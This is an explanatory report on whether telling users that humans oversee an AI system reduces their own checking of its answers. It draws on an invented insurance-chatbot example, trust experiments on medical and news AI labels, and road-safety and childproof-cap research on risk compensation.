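# Does advertised human oversight make users less careful with AI outputs?

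## What is claimed when an AI product says humans oversee it

Companies that offer AI systems to the public often say that people oversee them. A chatbot's page may mention a review team, or a news site may credit an editor with checking a machine-written article. Advertised oversight is any statement to users that humans review, monitor or can step into an AI system's work, whether or not the statement is true. People who believe that somebody else has made a thing safe may take less care themselves, a worry that is older than AI. If this happens with claims about AI oversight, a company could hire reviewers, tell its customers so, and leave those customers acting on more wrong answers than before. Few experiments have tested the idea on these claims, so much of the relevant evidence comes from roads, factories, medicine and news.

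In an invented case, called the insurer example in this report, a health insurer runs a chatbot on its website. Under the chat window, the insurer has printed one line: "Our specialists review the assistant's answers." A member whose doctor has recommended knee surgery asks whether the plan will pay for it, and the chatbot replies that the plan covers the treatment. The reply is wrong, because the plan pays for this operation only when the insurer has approved it beforehand. The member could find this out by telephoning or by reading the policy document, which is two clicks away. The question is whether the line under the chat window makes the member less likely to discover the error.

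### What the line could mean

The line is most naturally read as a promise of output review, meaning that a person checks the particular answer before or after the user sees it. The timing matters because a specialist can stop a reply from reaching the member only by reading it first. If the review happens the next morning, the specialist has to get a correction to the member before the operation.

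Some newsrooms already say that humans oversee their AI-generated text. The German tabloid Express publishes mostly AI-generated articles under the byline Klara Indernach, whose initials match the German abbreviation for AI. A note beneath each article says that the text was "edited and checked by the editorial team" and names the responsible editor. *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, by Felix Simon, compares this note with the label that the Philippine outlet Rappler puts on its automated summaries. Rappler's label warns that a summary "may have errors" and sends readers to the full article, which leaves the checking to them. Both outlets disclose the AI, but only Express advertises human oversight.

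The Express note is also a firmer commitment than the insurer's statement, because it refers to a particular text, is in the past tense, and has a name on it. The insurer's "Our specialists review the assistant's answers" would be defensible even if the specialists read only one answer in fifty.

Even when a person reads every answer, the review may accomplish little. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that draw up treatment plans with an AI tool called DocBot. One hospital uses the plans unchanged, while doctors at the other review them and can adapt them. But a doctor's approval does not in itself make a diagnosis more accurate, and patients have little hope of contesting a DocBot decision if the doctor has no authority to change it. The insurer's specialist might likewise skim the reply for tone and never open the member's plan.

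The insurer's line more likely refers to some looser form of oversight than to output review. Simon observes that requiring a human to validate every decision reduces the speed and scale that make AI attractive. A chatbot that answers within seconds almost certainly has no specialist reading each reply before it goes out.

Human oversight may mean monitoring after the fact, in which staff check a sample of past conversations, or those that software has flagged, for problems. If the insurer picks one chat in fifty at random, the chance that anyone reads this member's answer is 2 percent, and they may read it after the surgery. Staff who notice that the chatbot repeatedly fails to mention prior approval can still fix the fault, but this helps only members who ask later.

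Another form of oversight is escalation, where a person steps in when the user requests one. However good that person is, nobody looks at the answer until the user asks, and a user who sees nothing wrong has no particular reason to ask. Escalation therefore depends on the user's own care, which an oversight claim might weaken.

The remaining kind is institutional oversight, in which auditors, evaluators or safety staff examine the company or the model rather than the particular answer. It has become much more visible in the last months of 2026.

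### Overseen companies, unread answers

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026 that four outside organizations would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as intended). One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, described its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, study selected internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, and read a large number of transcripts. Reading transcripts is the closest of these to checking the answers users receive, but the transcripts come from earlier training and evaluation runs. Even if the insurer had built its chatbot on an OpenAI model, Transluce could do this work perfectly without anyone reading the sentence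 about knee surgery.

The outsiders at Anthropic come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives their number as six. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. This matters for how soon Anthropic could build much more powerful systems, but it has almost no bearing on whether a given reply to a customer is true.

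President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor the model, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of the board receives everyone's reports. Most of the people involved therefore review other people's checks. The internal controls also cover models in use, but the dangers the accord lists for them are on the scale of cyberattacks and chemical threats. None of the four layers requires a person to read what a chatbot told a customer about an operation.

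The wording that reaches the public is less exact. The companies have agreed to hire, in the White House's words, "an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31 (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). An insurer could also use "monitor" to describe staff who read chats. Hiring an auditor also does not mean that an audit has taken place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

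The programs exist for other purposes, so none of this is a defect in them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research group GovAI, recommends that embedded evaluators cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment. Such work may improve answers in general, since fixing a fault in a model fixes it for every user, but it cannot catch a particular wrong answer that the member is reading.

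Companies can also advertise more institutional oversight than is in place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to that, and in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx calls the assessors' scopes "very narrow". Industry leaders also present safety measures as a reason for trust. "Safety is how trust is earned," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing of the accord (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A person may reasonably trust a company more for having auditors and still have no better reason to believe a particular answer.

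### Doubting, checking and acting

"Being careful" with an AI answer can refer to several things that don't always occur together. The terms here follow *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source. Reliance is letting the answer affect one's decision. Vigilance, or carefulness in the everyday sense, is skepticism and verification together.

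The insurer's member could show almost any mixture of skepticism, verification and reliance. One member might know that chatbots get insurance rules wrong and mean to check the reply, but have a long day and book the surgery anyway. This member is skeptical but relies on the reply without verifying it. Another might have no doubts but open the policy document to copy a reference number and notice the clause about prior approval, which is verification without skepticism. A third might distrust chatbots on principle, ignore the reply and postpone the operation. This member neither relies on the reply nor verifies it, and if the reply was correct, the delay is what causes harm.

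People can check an AI's answer and still miss an error. A member who checks a false answer by reading the wrong section of a sixty-page policy comes away more confident in that answer. So it helps to separate how often people check from their catch rate, the share of errors they find.

If specialists correct most of the chatbot's mistakes, members ought to rely on it more, so greater reliance does not by itself show carelessness. To show carelessness, researchers would need to observe whether members doubt or check its answers. A questionnaire in which people say they trust a reviewed chatbot more is even weaker evidence, because it records neither what they checked nor what they did.

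### Oversight and its announcement

Whether oversight exists and whether a company advertises it are separate facts, which gives four possible situations. In the insurer example, with output review as the kind of oversight at issue, they look like this:

| | Specialists review the answers | Nobody reviews the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The page states that specialists review them** | Announced review | Empty claim |
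| **The page makes no such statement** | Silent review | Plain chatbot |

Comparing the empty claim with the plain chatbot shows the effect of the claim alone, since neither has reviewers catching errors. Any difference in how much users check, or in harm, comes from the claim. Comparing announced review with silent review shows the claim's effect when reviewers are at work. The difference between silent review and the plain chatbot shows what reviewers contribute when users behave as usual.

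A company that introduces human review and tells its customers about it moves from a plain chatbot to announced review. Comparing these two matters most for policy, but the result is hard to interpret alone. If harm is equal in both, the review may have been useless and the announcement ignored, or reviewers may have caught many errors while reassured users let through just as many that they would once have caught. Only the other comparisons can show which explanation is right.

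Announced review and the empty claim look the same to members, so members should check equally often under both, at least until experience teaches them which one they are in. Any difference in harm would then come from the reviewers. A researcher who only wants to know whether the claim changes checking can vary the claim on the page without using any reviewers.

A claim about institutional oversight can mislead users even when it is true. Suppose independent experts do oversee the AI model behind the insurer's chatbot, and the insurer says so. A member who takes this to mean that someone has looked at the chatbot's reply is in the same position regarding the knee surgery as a member who has read an empty claim.

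### The argument in five premises

The case that advertised oversight can backfire needs five things to be true:

1. Users notice the claim and believe it.
2. Their belief lowers the risk they perceive, or their sense that checking is their responsibility.
3. They then check less.
4. The reviewer does not make up for the checking that users have dropped.
5. Total harm rises.

The second premise uses "or" to join two different thoughts. One member concludes that a reviewed answer is probably right. This fits risk compensation, which means taking less care because one feels better protected. Another member thinks the answer may well be wrong but that finding the mistake is the specialist's job. This fits social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task because others share it. Either thought could lead a member to leave the same policy document unread.

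The argument can fail at any step. Members may never read the line below the chat window. They may believe it and feel safer, yet check no less because they weren't checking to begin with. Or they may check less, but the specialists may catch far more errors than members ever did, leaving everyone better off.

The fifth premise does not follow automatically from the fourth, because the number of missed errors does not measure harm. A few missed errors about surgery can do more harm than many about office hours. The claim of oversight may also change who uses the chatbot. Some members who would otherwise have guessed or asked a worse source may use it because specialists supposedly oversee it, and even an imperfect answer could leave them better off. Others may use it instead of making a telephone call that would have answered their question correctly.

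Whether users become less careful depends on the first three premises. All five must hold for the announcement of oversight to leave people worse off than an unsupervised chatbot with no announcement would.

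## Trust: what people believe when told a human is involved

The line under the insurer's chat window can only affect members who read it. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes an experiment in which about 2,000 Americans read news articles with the same notice about AI use in different positions. More than 80 percent said they noticed it at the bottom of the article or in a sidebar, but only 44 percent said so when they had to hover over a label to see it. Trusting News, which trains journalists to earn their audiences' trust, ran the study with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. The insurer's line is always visible, so the higher figure is probably the better guide, though people in a study may read more of a page than a member asking about knee surgery.

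It is harder to find out whether people believe such a claim, because researchers seldom ask participants if they think the human really does the work. They tell participants that a human is involved and then measure trust. If trust rises, participants presumably believed the claim, but if it doesn't change, they may have disbelieved the claim or thought the human would make no difference.

### Care plans, visas and parking permits

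In 2021 Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo published an experiment on the use of AI to help prepare nursing care plans in Japan. Aoki assured some respondents that "humans are still in the decision loop". According to Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a larger share of these respondents than of the others trusted an AI-assisted plan more than one made without AI. Aoki also told some respondents what the AI was for, but found no strong evidence that this affected their trust.

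This is close to comparing the empty claim with the plain chatbot, because respondents had only the statement to judge by. But a human "in the decision loop" suggests someone with the power to decide, and the insurer doesn't say its specialists have that power. Respondents were also judging a service they had never used.

*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* groups Aoki's result with research on the sense of control, such as an experiment in which people minded an imperfect algorithm less when they could adjust its output slightly. The parallel is loose, because telling people that a human remains in control doesn't give them any control themselves.

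The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports an experiment on decisions about visas and parking permits. People were more willing to accept AI in these decisions when humans had a part in them, but the system's cost and accuracy seemed to influence them more.

### A doctor behind the chatbot

Experiments on medical advice give less support to the idea that human involvement increases trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two experiments in which a total of 2,280 people read the same four exchanges between a layperson and a digital health service, on topics such as reflux and giving up smoking. The exchanges differed only in whether the answers were attributed to a physician, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot working with a physician. In the second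 experiment, people who saw the combined label were also told that "all responses on this platform are reviewed by a licensed medical doctor", which is nearly the same as the insurer's statement.

In the first experiment, participants rated the physician's advice as more reliable than the chatbot's by 0.28 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. The gap between the physician and the supervised chatbot was 0.29, so adding a doctor did not make the chatbot's advice seem more reliable. Empathy ratings followed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.27 and 0.26. The second experiment, with a sample that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, had similar results. People were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI, whether or not a doctor was involved too.

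Reis and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But the insurer's member already knows that a machine is answering, so the relevant comparison for advertised oversight is between the two chatbots. The doctor's supervision did not measurably raise these ratings. With 350 people per label, the first experiment would very probably have detected a boost as large as the AI penalty, though it could have missed a smaller one. Inattention is also a poor explanation, because the second experiment excluded the roughly one in ten participants who could not name the stated author at the end.

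Participants could save a link to the platform. Of those who had read about the doctor's review, 22.9 percent did, compared with 18.5 percent of those who had read about the chatbot alone. This was the only hint that the review reassured people, and with 410 people per label, chance could easily produce a gap that size.

Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, found much the same result among 249 people who considered diagnoses of AIDS or heart disease. Average trust in the diagnosis was between 4.34 and 4.55 for AI alone, between 4.39 and 4.56 for AI with human involvement, and at least 4.78 for a physician. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, found that AI use can also lower people's opinion of the physician. Participants thought a physician less competent, trustworthy and empathic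 after learning that the physician used AI, even for administrative work.

Patients who talk about oversight directly sound much more in favor of it. Respondents to *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents for clinical trials, said they trusted AI least when it worked without human involvement. In a workshop for *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, a person with Parkinson's disease said, "It's always good to know that someone is supervising the decision."

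Differences in the questions may explain part of this disagreement. Asking people about AI with and without a human draws their attention to the contrast, and Aoki likewise asked respondents to compare plans made with and without AI. Participants in the study by Reis and colleagues saw a single label and rated what they had read, which is more like the position of an insurer's customer. Reis and colleagues contrast their result with research in which people learned that humans would unequivocally remain the decision-makers, and suggest that the framing of the AI's role may be pivotal.

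In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine appointments with an eye doctor. Their trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 on a seven-point scale when the AI only highlighted features of the retinal images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In a second experiment with 570 people, this difference appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor examined the images first. In written comments, participants worried that a mistaken AI would bias the doctor.

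The finding concerns doctors using AI as a tool, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. Still, it suggests that people care whether the human forms an independent judgment, not just whether a human is involved. A specialist who "reviews the assistant's answers" starts from the chatbot's answer, which is closer to the arrangement that participants trusted less.

### Labels on the news

Trusting News' *Emphasize human involvement to build trust with your use of AI* recommends that newsrooms highlight human oversight. The advice draws on a survey of 2,000 Americans about the wording of AI notices, conducted with the University of Minnesota. People said they felt more comfortable when they knew that journalists were overseeing AI-generated work. The newsletter cites as a cautionary example the Los Angeles Times, which told readers that journalists did not review its AI-generated counterpoints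 to opinion pieces before publication. Trusting News approves of the disclosure but warns that removing human oversight can fuel skepticism. Some skepticism would be useful, however, to people reading unreviewed text.

A larger experiment, with 3,995 people, tested labels that disclosed AI use in increasing detail. The labels disclosed it either alone or with added statements on how the newsroom used AI, on human review, and on why it used AI. Other participants saw no label or a label stating that no AI was used. Trusting News found that confidence in the news organization rose as the AI disclosures included more information, but it remained lower than among people who saw no label or read that no AI was used.

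The label that mentioned human review was also longer than the one without it, so some of the gain may have come from the extra detail. Fuller labels raised confidence mostly among people who already trusted the news, while those who distrusted it had equally low confidence whichever label they saw. If insurance customers are similar, an oversight claim would most reassure members who were already inclined to believe the chatbot.

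Reactions on real news sites were mixed as well. Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland added notices about their use of AI to their stories, and most of the notices said that a journalist had reviewed the AI's work. Of the readers who answered a survey linked from the notice, 42 percent said the notice made them less likely to trust the story, and 30 percent said it made them more likely to. People with strong feelings about AI were probably overrepresented among the respondents.

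Other studies of wording address oversight less directly. Patrick Merle and colleagues found that people considered messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*. "Assisted" implies a human author, but not necessarily human review. The detailed notices in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) confirmed human editorial oversight, described what the AI had done, and gave a contact for reporting errors. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, concludes that neither brief nor detailed notices build trust as journalists hope. Because the detailed notices combined several kinds of information, it is hard to tell what the oversight statement contributed.

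A notice that an editor has checked an AI-written article may be how the reader learns that AI wrote it, so the notice may raise the concern it is meant to ease. People who type a question into a chatbot already know they are using AI. The insurer's claim might therefore raise trust where an equivalent news label lowers it, although the medical experiments give little reason to expect a large rise.

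### Overseers far from the answer

These experiments concern people close to the work, such as doctors and editors, rather than auditors or safety evaluators. Some evidence suggests that people are also reassured by humans who never see the case at hand. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that participants trusted an AI's decision more if people had trained the AI than if automated methods had. When a human made the decision, the method of training made no difference. The paper concludes that trust increases only if a human is involved, either in training or in making the decision.

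People may react the same way to institutional oversight, which is just as remote from the particular answer. One participant trusted the data scientists who trained the AI "to know what they're doing", but another pointed out that scientists could train an AI to be unfair and outsiders would have no way to judge.

Trust may also depend on who the overseers are. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a US survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in which people had only low to moderate trust in any institution to develop and manage AI in the public interest. University researchers ranked highest, tech companies lower, and Facebook, which had just been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, last. An insurer that named a university as its evaluator might reassure members more than one that mentioned "our specialists", even though the university would be less directly involved in the answer about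 knee surgery.

Official approval creates a similar problem. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object to the EU using law to label AI "trustworthy", because the label blurs the difference between how much people trust a system and how much they should.

### What a human seems to offer

Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, who imagined the DocBot hospitals in their In-Mind article, collect reasons why people might welcome human involvement. A human may prevent errors, show empathy and consider individual circumstances. People may also expect a human to be easier to persuade, to explain a decision, and to answer for it if it goes wrong. Even a human whose role is purely symbolic can make a new procedure feel familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does for someone paying with a phone.

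Not all of this bears on whether an answer needs checking. A member who thinks that the specialists correct errors has reason to expect the chatbot to be right about the surgery. Liking the idea of a sympathetic person at the insurer gives no such reason, and neither does having someone to appeal to, which helps only once the bill arrives. Having someone to blame is a less clear case, because a member who expects the insurer to pay for its specialists' mistakes may worry less about whether the answer is true.

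How much people want a human involved probably also depends on the question. In another study by Aoki, which Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also review, people in Japan trusted government chatbots less on parental support than on taxes or sorting waste. Aoki's explanation is that advising parents takes judgment and empathy. A question about insurance coverage seems more like a tax question than a parenting one, so members may feel less need for a human.

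Langer, Baum and Laux warn that people can hold all these beliefs when the human changes nothing. Patients may count on a doctor to explain DocBot's diagnosis when the doctor doesn't understand it either. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt go further and suggest that trust in AI may be "gameable": developers could install ineffective human oversight and gain trust in the short run. (Johann Laux is an author of both works, so they are not independent opinions.)

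Even sensible users can trust a useless human review as much as an excellent one, because the two look the same in the chat window.

The evidence behind the warning is weaker than In-Mind suggests. The article says there is strong evidence that adding a human can make people more willing to adopt AI. It cites two works to show that people are more comfortable with human involvement, but in one of them, by Reis and colleagues, participants rated the supervised chatbot no better than the unsupervised one.

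### From ratings to behavior

Trust can also change without much effect on what people intend to do. Participants in a study by Schaffernak and colleagues trusted a doctor's decision less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis, but their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly. Intentions can also differ from behavior. An experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, described in the review by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, came closer to measuring reliance by testing how much weight people gave to forecasts of political events and criminal reoffending. People gave an expert's judgment more weight when the expert had seen an algorithm's advice, but that weight does not show whether anyone verified the forecast.

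In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that use or acceptance alone cannot show whether people rely on AI appropriately, and that researchers have to compare behavior with evidence of how trustworthy the system is. Most of the studies on oversight claims don't allow this comparison. In the study by Reis and colleagues, a physician had checked every answer for medical accuracy, so participants would have been right to trust the advice completely. The task also didn't involve finding mistakes. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* is unusual in also recording whether readers checked sources.

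Whether an answer seems intuitive may matter more than any label. In the experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice from a nurse more credible than the same kind of advice from AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive made a bigger difference. The chatbot's reply about knee surgery seems intuitive because a doctor has recommended the operation and health insurance is meant to pay for treatment, so many members might accept it with or without the line about specialists.

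But a claim that leaves trust unchanged could still make people less careful, if they leave the checking to the specialists.

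## Risk compensation: when protection makes people take more risk

People suspected that feeling protected leads to more risk-taking even before there were seat-belt laws. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes a 1938 paper by Gibson and Crooks, who thought that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn how quickly the car could stop and leave themselves less room. In a 2000 lecture, James Hedlund described the general theory as the idea that people "use up" added safety by taking more risks.

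Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from studies of road safety, with some from studies of medicine bottles and bicycle helmets. None of it concerns claims about AI, so it can only suggest how the insurer's member might behave.

### Peltzman's trade and Wilde's thermostat

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975. In the 1960s the US government had begun requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protective equipment in cars. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to compare actual deaths with the number expected without the rules, allowing for factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers. The rules seemed to have made no difference to the death rate. Part of the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged property had become more common.

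In Peltzman's explanation, drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. Protective equipment lowers the risk of death at any given intensity, so drivers choose to drive more intensely. Suppose the equipment cuts that risk by 25 percent, and risk rises in proportion to intensity. Drivers who increase their intensity by 10 percent still face 17.5 percent less risk than before. An increase of one third cancels the gain, and a larger one puts them in more danger than before. The theory does not predict which of these outcomes will happen.

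The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with risk homeostasis, the theory that people have a target level of risk they will accept in return for the benefits of an activity. They keep comparing this target with the risk they perceive and adjust their behavior to close the gap. In the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), Wilde compares this to a thermostat. A slow heater or an insensitive thermometer makes the temperature swing more widely, but the average stays at the set temperature. According to the theory, better brakes can lower the accident rate only until drivers notice that they have become safer, and a lasting improvement requires people to want less risk.

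Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, presumably because drivers were nervous and took great care. Within about a year, accident rates had returned to their earlier levels.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis, which people often treat as one theory. Risk compensation is a pattern of behavior in which one action that lowers the chance of harm prompts another that raises it. Risk homeostasis is a proposed explanation for this pattern, in which people have a psychological drive to keep perceived risk at a preferred level. In the study, people came closer to someone wearing a mask, but this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

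If Peltzman is right, an insurer's member who reads that specialists review the answers might check them somewhat less often and still be better protected overall. If Wilde is right, the member will cut back on checking until a costly mistake seems as likely as it did before. Peltzman's weaker theory is enough to support the argument that advertised oversight makes users less careful.

### What seat-belt laws did

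Seat-belt laws are a fairly clean test of risk compensation, because seat belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists. If more pedestrians and cyclists die after a law takes effect, the belts may have made drivers less careful.

Britain's seat belt law took effect at the end of January 1983. Harvey and Durbin, whose study Vrolix reviews, compared monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984 and estimated that the law reduced casualties among car drivers by 23 percent. Deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin left open whether risk compensation or something else caused the rise.

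Evans and Graham looked for the same pattern in all 50 US states between 1975 and 1987. Deaths among car occupants fell by about 8 percent, roughly what engineers had predicted, so Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis. They did find some signs of compensation in states where police could penalize an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offense. Deaths there rose by 3.4 percent among motorcyclists, 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists. These increases are a little puzzling as evidence of compensation, since weak enforcement should have led fewer drivers to wear belts.

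In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested for risk compensation and found no significant evidence that wearing seat belts made drivers more dangerous to other people. Many earlier researchers had compared places or years with and without a seat belt law, but a law's effect depends on how many people obey it. Cohen and Einav instead used data on how many people wore belts across the United States, and allowed for the possibility that danger on the roads also affects belt use. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated.

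Peltzman's original result has not held up well either. Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the use of risk compensation in HIV prevention, calls Peltzman's results erroneous.

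Experiments that observe drivers give more support to risk compensation. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts around a track with and without a seat belt. Those who started without a belt and then put one on drove faster. In the Netherlands, Janssen asked people who didn't usually wear a belt to buckle up on a 105-kilometer freeway route, and they also sped up. So belts can change how someone drives even if the effect on deaths is too small to detect. The go-kart result also suggests that people respond to a change in their protection. If so, members who used the insurer's chatbot before the line appeared might react to it more than new members would.

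### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* tested a prediction from Wilde's theory that these brakes would not reduce accidents because drivers would become less cautious. The researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs that were identical except that only some had anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

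The cabs with better brakes had slightly more accidents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Vrolix, their drivers also went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. A further year of records showed no overall difference in accidents, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including inattention from feeling safer and overestimating how much the brakes could do.

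Random assignment makes this more convincing than most road studies, because cautious drivers could not choose the safer cabs. Comparisons can mislead when people choose their own protection. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists*, a study of riders in Taiwan, found that those without helmets were more likely to be drunk or unlicensed, and concluded that there was no evident risk compensation. But people willing to ride drunk may also be more willing to ride without a helmet, so this finding is weak evidence about how wearing a helmet changes a given rider's behavior.

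The Munich result does not prove that drivers exactly offset the added safety, because a statistically insignificant difference could still reflect a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Taxi drivers also have more to gain from better brakes than most people, since they can use them to make quicker trips and earn more fares. In Oslo, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for other taxis.

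Accident statistics for ordinary cars point in a similar direction. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, summarizes studies in which an increase in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the advantage of anti-lock brakes. But a change in how people drive is only one possible reason. Evans and Gerrish found that cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads, but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops quickly is more likely to be hit by a following car that can't, even if neither driver has changed how they drive.

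### The lulling effect of childproof caps

A medicine bottle with a safety cap is more like the insurer's chat window than a taxi is, because the bottle's owner is told about a protection against somebody else's mistake. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that the caps had no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisonings among children, while poisonings from other painkillers rose. He thought that parents had become less careful with medicines in general.

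The blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* quotes Viscusi's figures. Painkillers other than aspirin poisoned 1.1 of every 1,000 children under five in 1971 and 1.5 in 1980. Rising sales explained part of the increase, but 47 percent came from an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. Viscusi estimated that this shift caused 3,500 additional poisonings a year, most of which would not have been fatal. Because it added only about one poisoning a year for every 5,300 children, few parents could have learned from experience that they had become too relaxed.

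Viscusi suggested that the caps may have backfired because some parents left them off, finding them hard to open, while others gave children easier access to the bottles because they were supposedly "child proof". Only the second group has a counterpart among chatbot users. The insurer's line doesn't inconvenience anyone, so users have no reason to work around it, and any part of the lulling effect that came from the caps being hard to open would not carry over.

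Perhaps the most worrying possibility for AI is that carelessness spreads to other products. Viscusi argued that parents do not adjust their caution for each bottle, so safety caps on some medicines made them careless with others. A member reassured by the insurer's line about human review might likewise become less careful with another company's chatbot, which nobody reviews. A comparison of answers from the insurer's chatbot alone would miss this harm.

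But Viscusi inferred parents' carelessness mostly from poisoning rates. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), he concedes that one cannot separate the regulation's effect from other changes in behavior during the 1970s. Painkiller poisonings could have risen for a reason that sales figures don't capture.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reached a much more favorable conclusion. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that the packaging for aspirin and oral prescription medicines had saved about 700 children since the early 1970s, after allowing for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. The agency had an interest in the rule's success. But the two findings could both be right, because Viscusi counted poisonings and the agency counted deaths. Caps that slow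 children down might leave the number of poisonings unchanged but reduce deaths, because each child swallows fewer pills.

The lulling effect is a plausible explanation of the closest case, but a serious rival estimate counts against it. That case resembles the insurer's situation more than the Munich trial does, but it is weaker evidence that people became careless.

### How much safety people use up

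Critics of Wilde accept that people adapt, but not that they adapt all the way back to their old level of risk. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, writes that there is no scientific reason to expect collision rates to return to their previous level. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a column by one of the go-kart researchers, takes a similar view. American football players hit harder in pads and helmets but have far fewer injuries than they would without them.

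The supposed mechanism also has little direct support. In a doctoral thesis at Delft, Timo Melman repeated three well-known experiments on how drivers adapt. Drivers changed their speed a great deal when the road became wider or narrower, but none of the quantities they were predicted to hold constant, such as experienced risk and effort, stayed constant.

Wilde's defense of risk homeostasis depends partly on which accident rate one uses. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Wilde accepts that accidents per kilometer fell greatly over the twentieth century. But the theory predicts a stable rate per hour on the road or per head of population, and Wilde argues that the rate per head showed no downward trend after accounting for periods of high unemployment. If safer cars lead people to drive further, the same number of people can die even though each trip is safer. Wilde can also explain short-lived improvements,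 because drivers take time to notice that conditions have changed.

This defense is hard to test. Elvik, whose objection Masliah summarizes, points out that Wilde's supporters can explain any result. They can say that people have returned to their target level of risk if accidents don't fall, and that the target must have changed if they do. Wilde gives no independent way to measure the target, so neither result can count against the theory.

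The case for risk compensation is stronger without the claim that it cancels all the benefit of protection. Dulisse reexamined British data on the seat-belt law, argued that earlier researchers had diluted the effect by including irrelevant accidents, and estimated that injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rose by 7 to 13 percent. That is a real harm, but it is well short of canceling a large fall in injuries to drivers.

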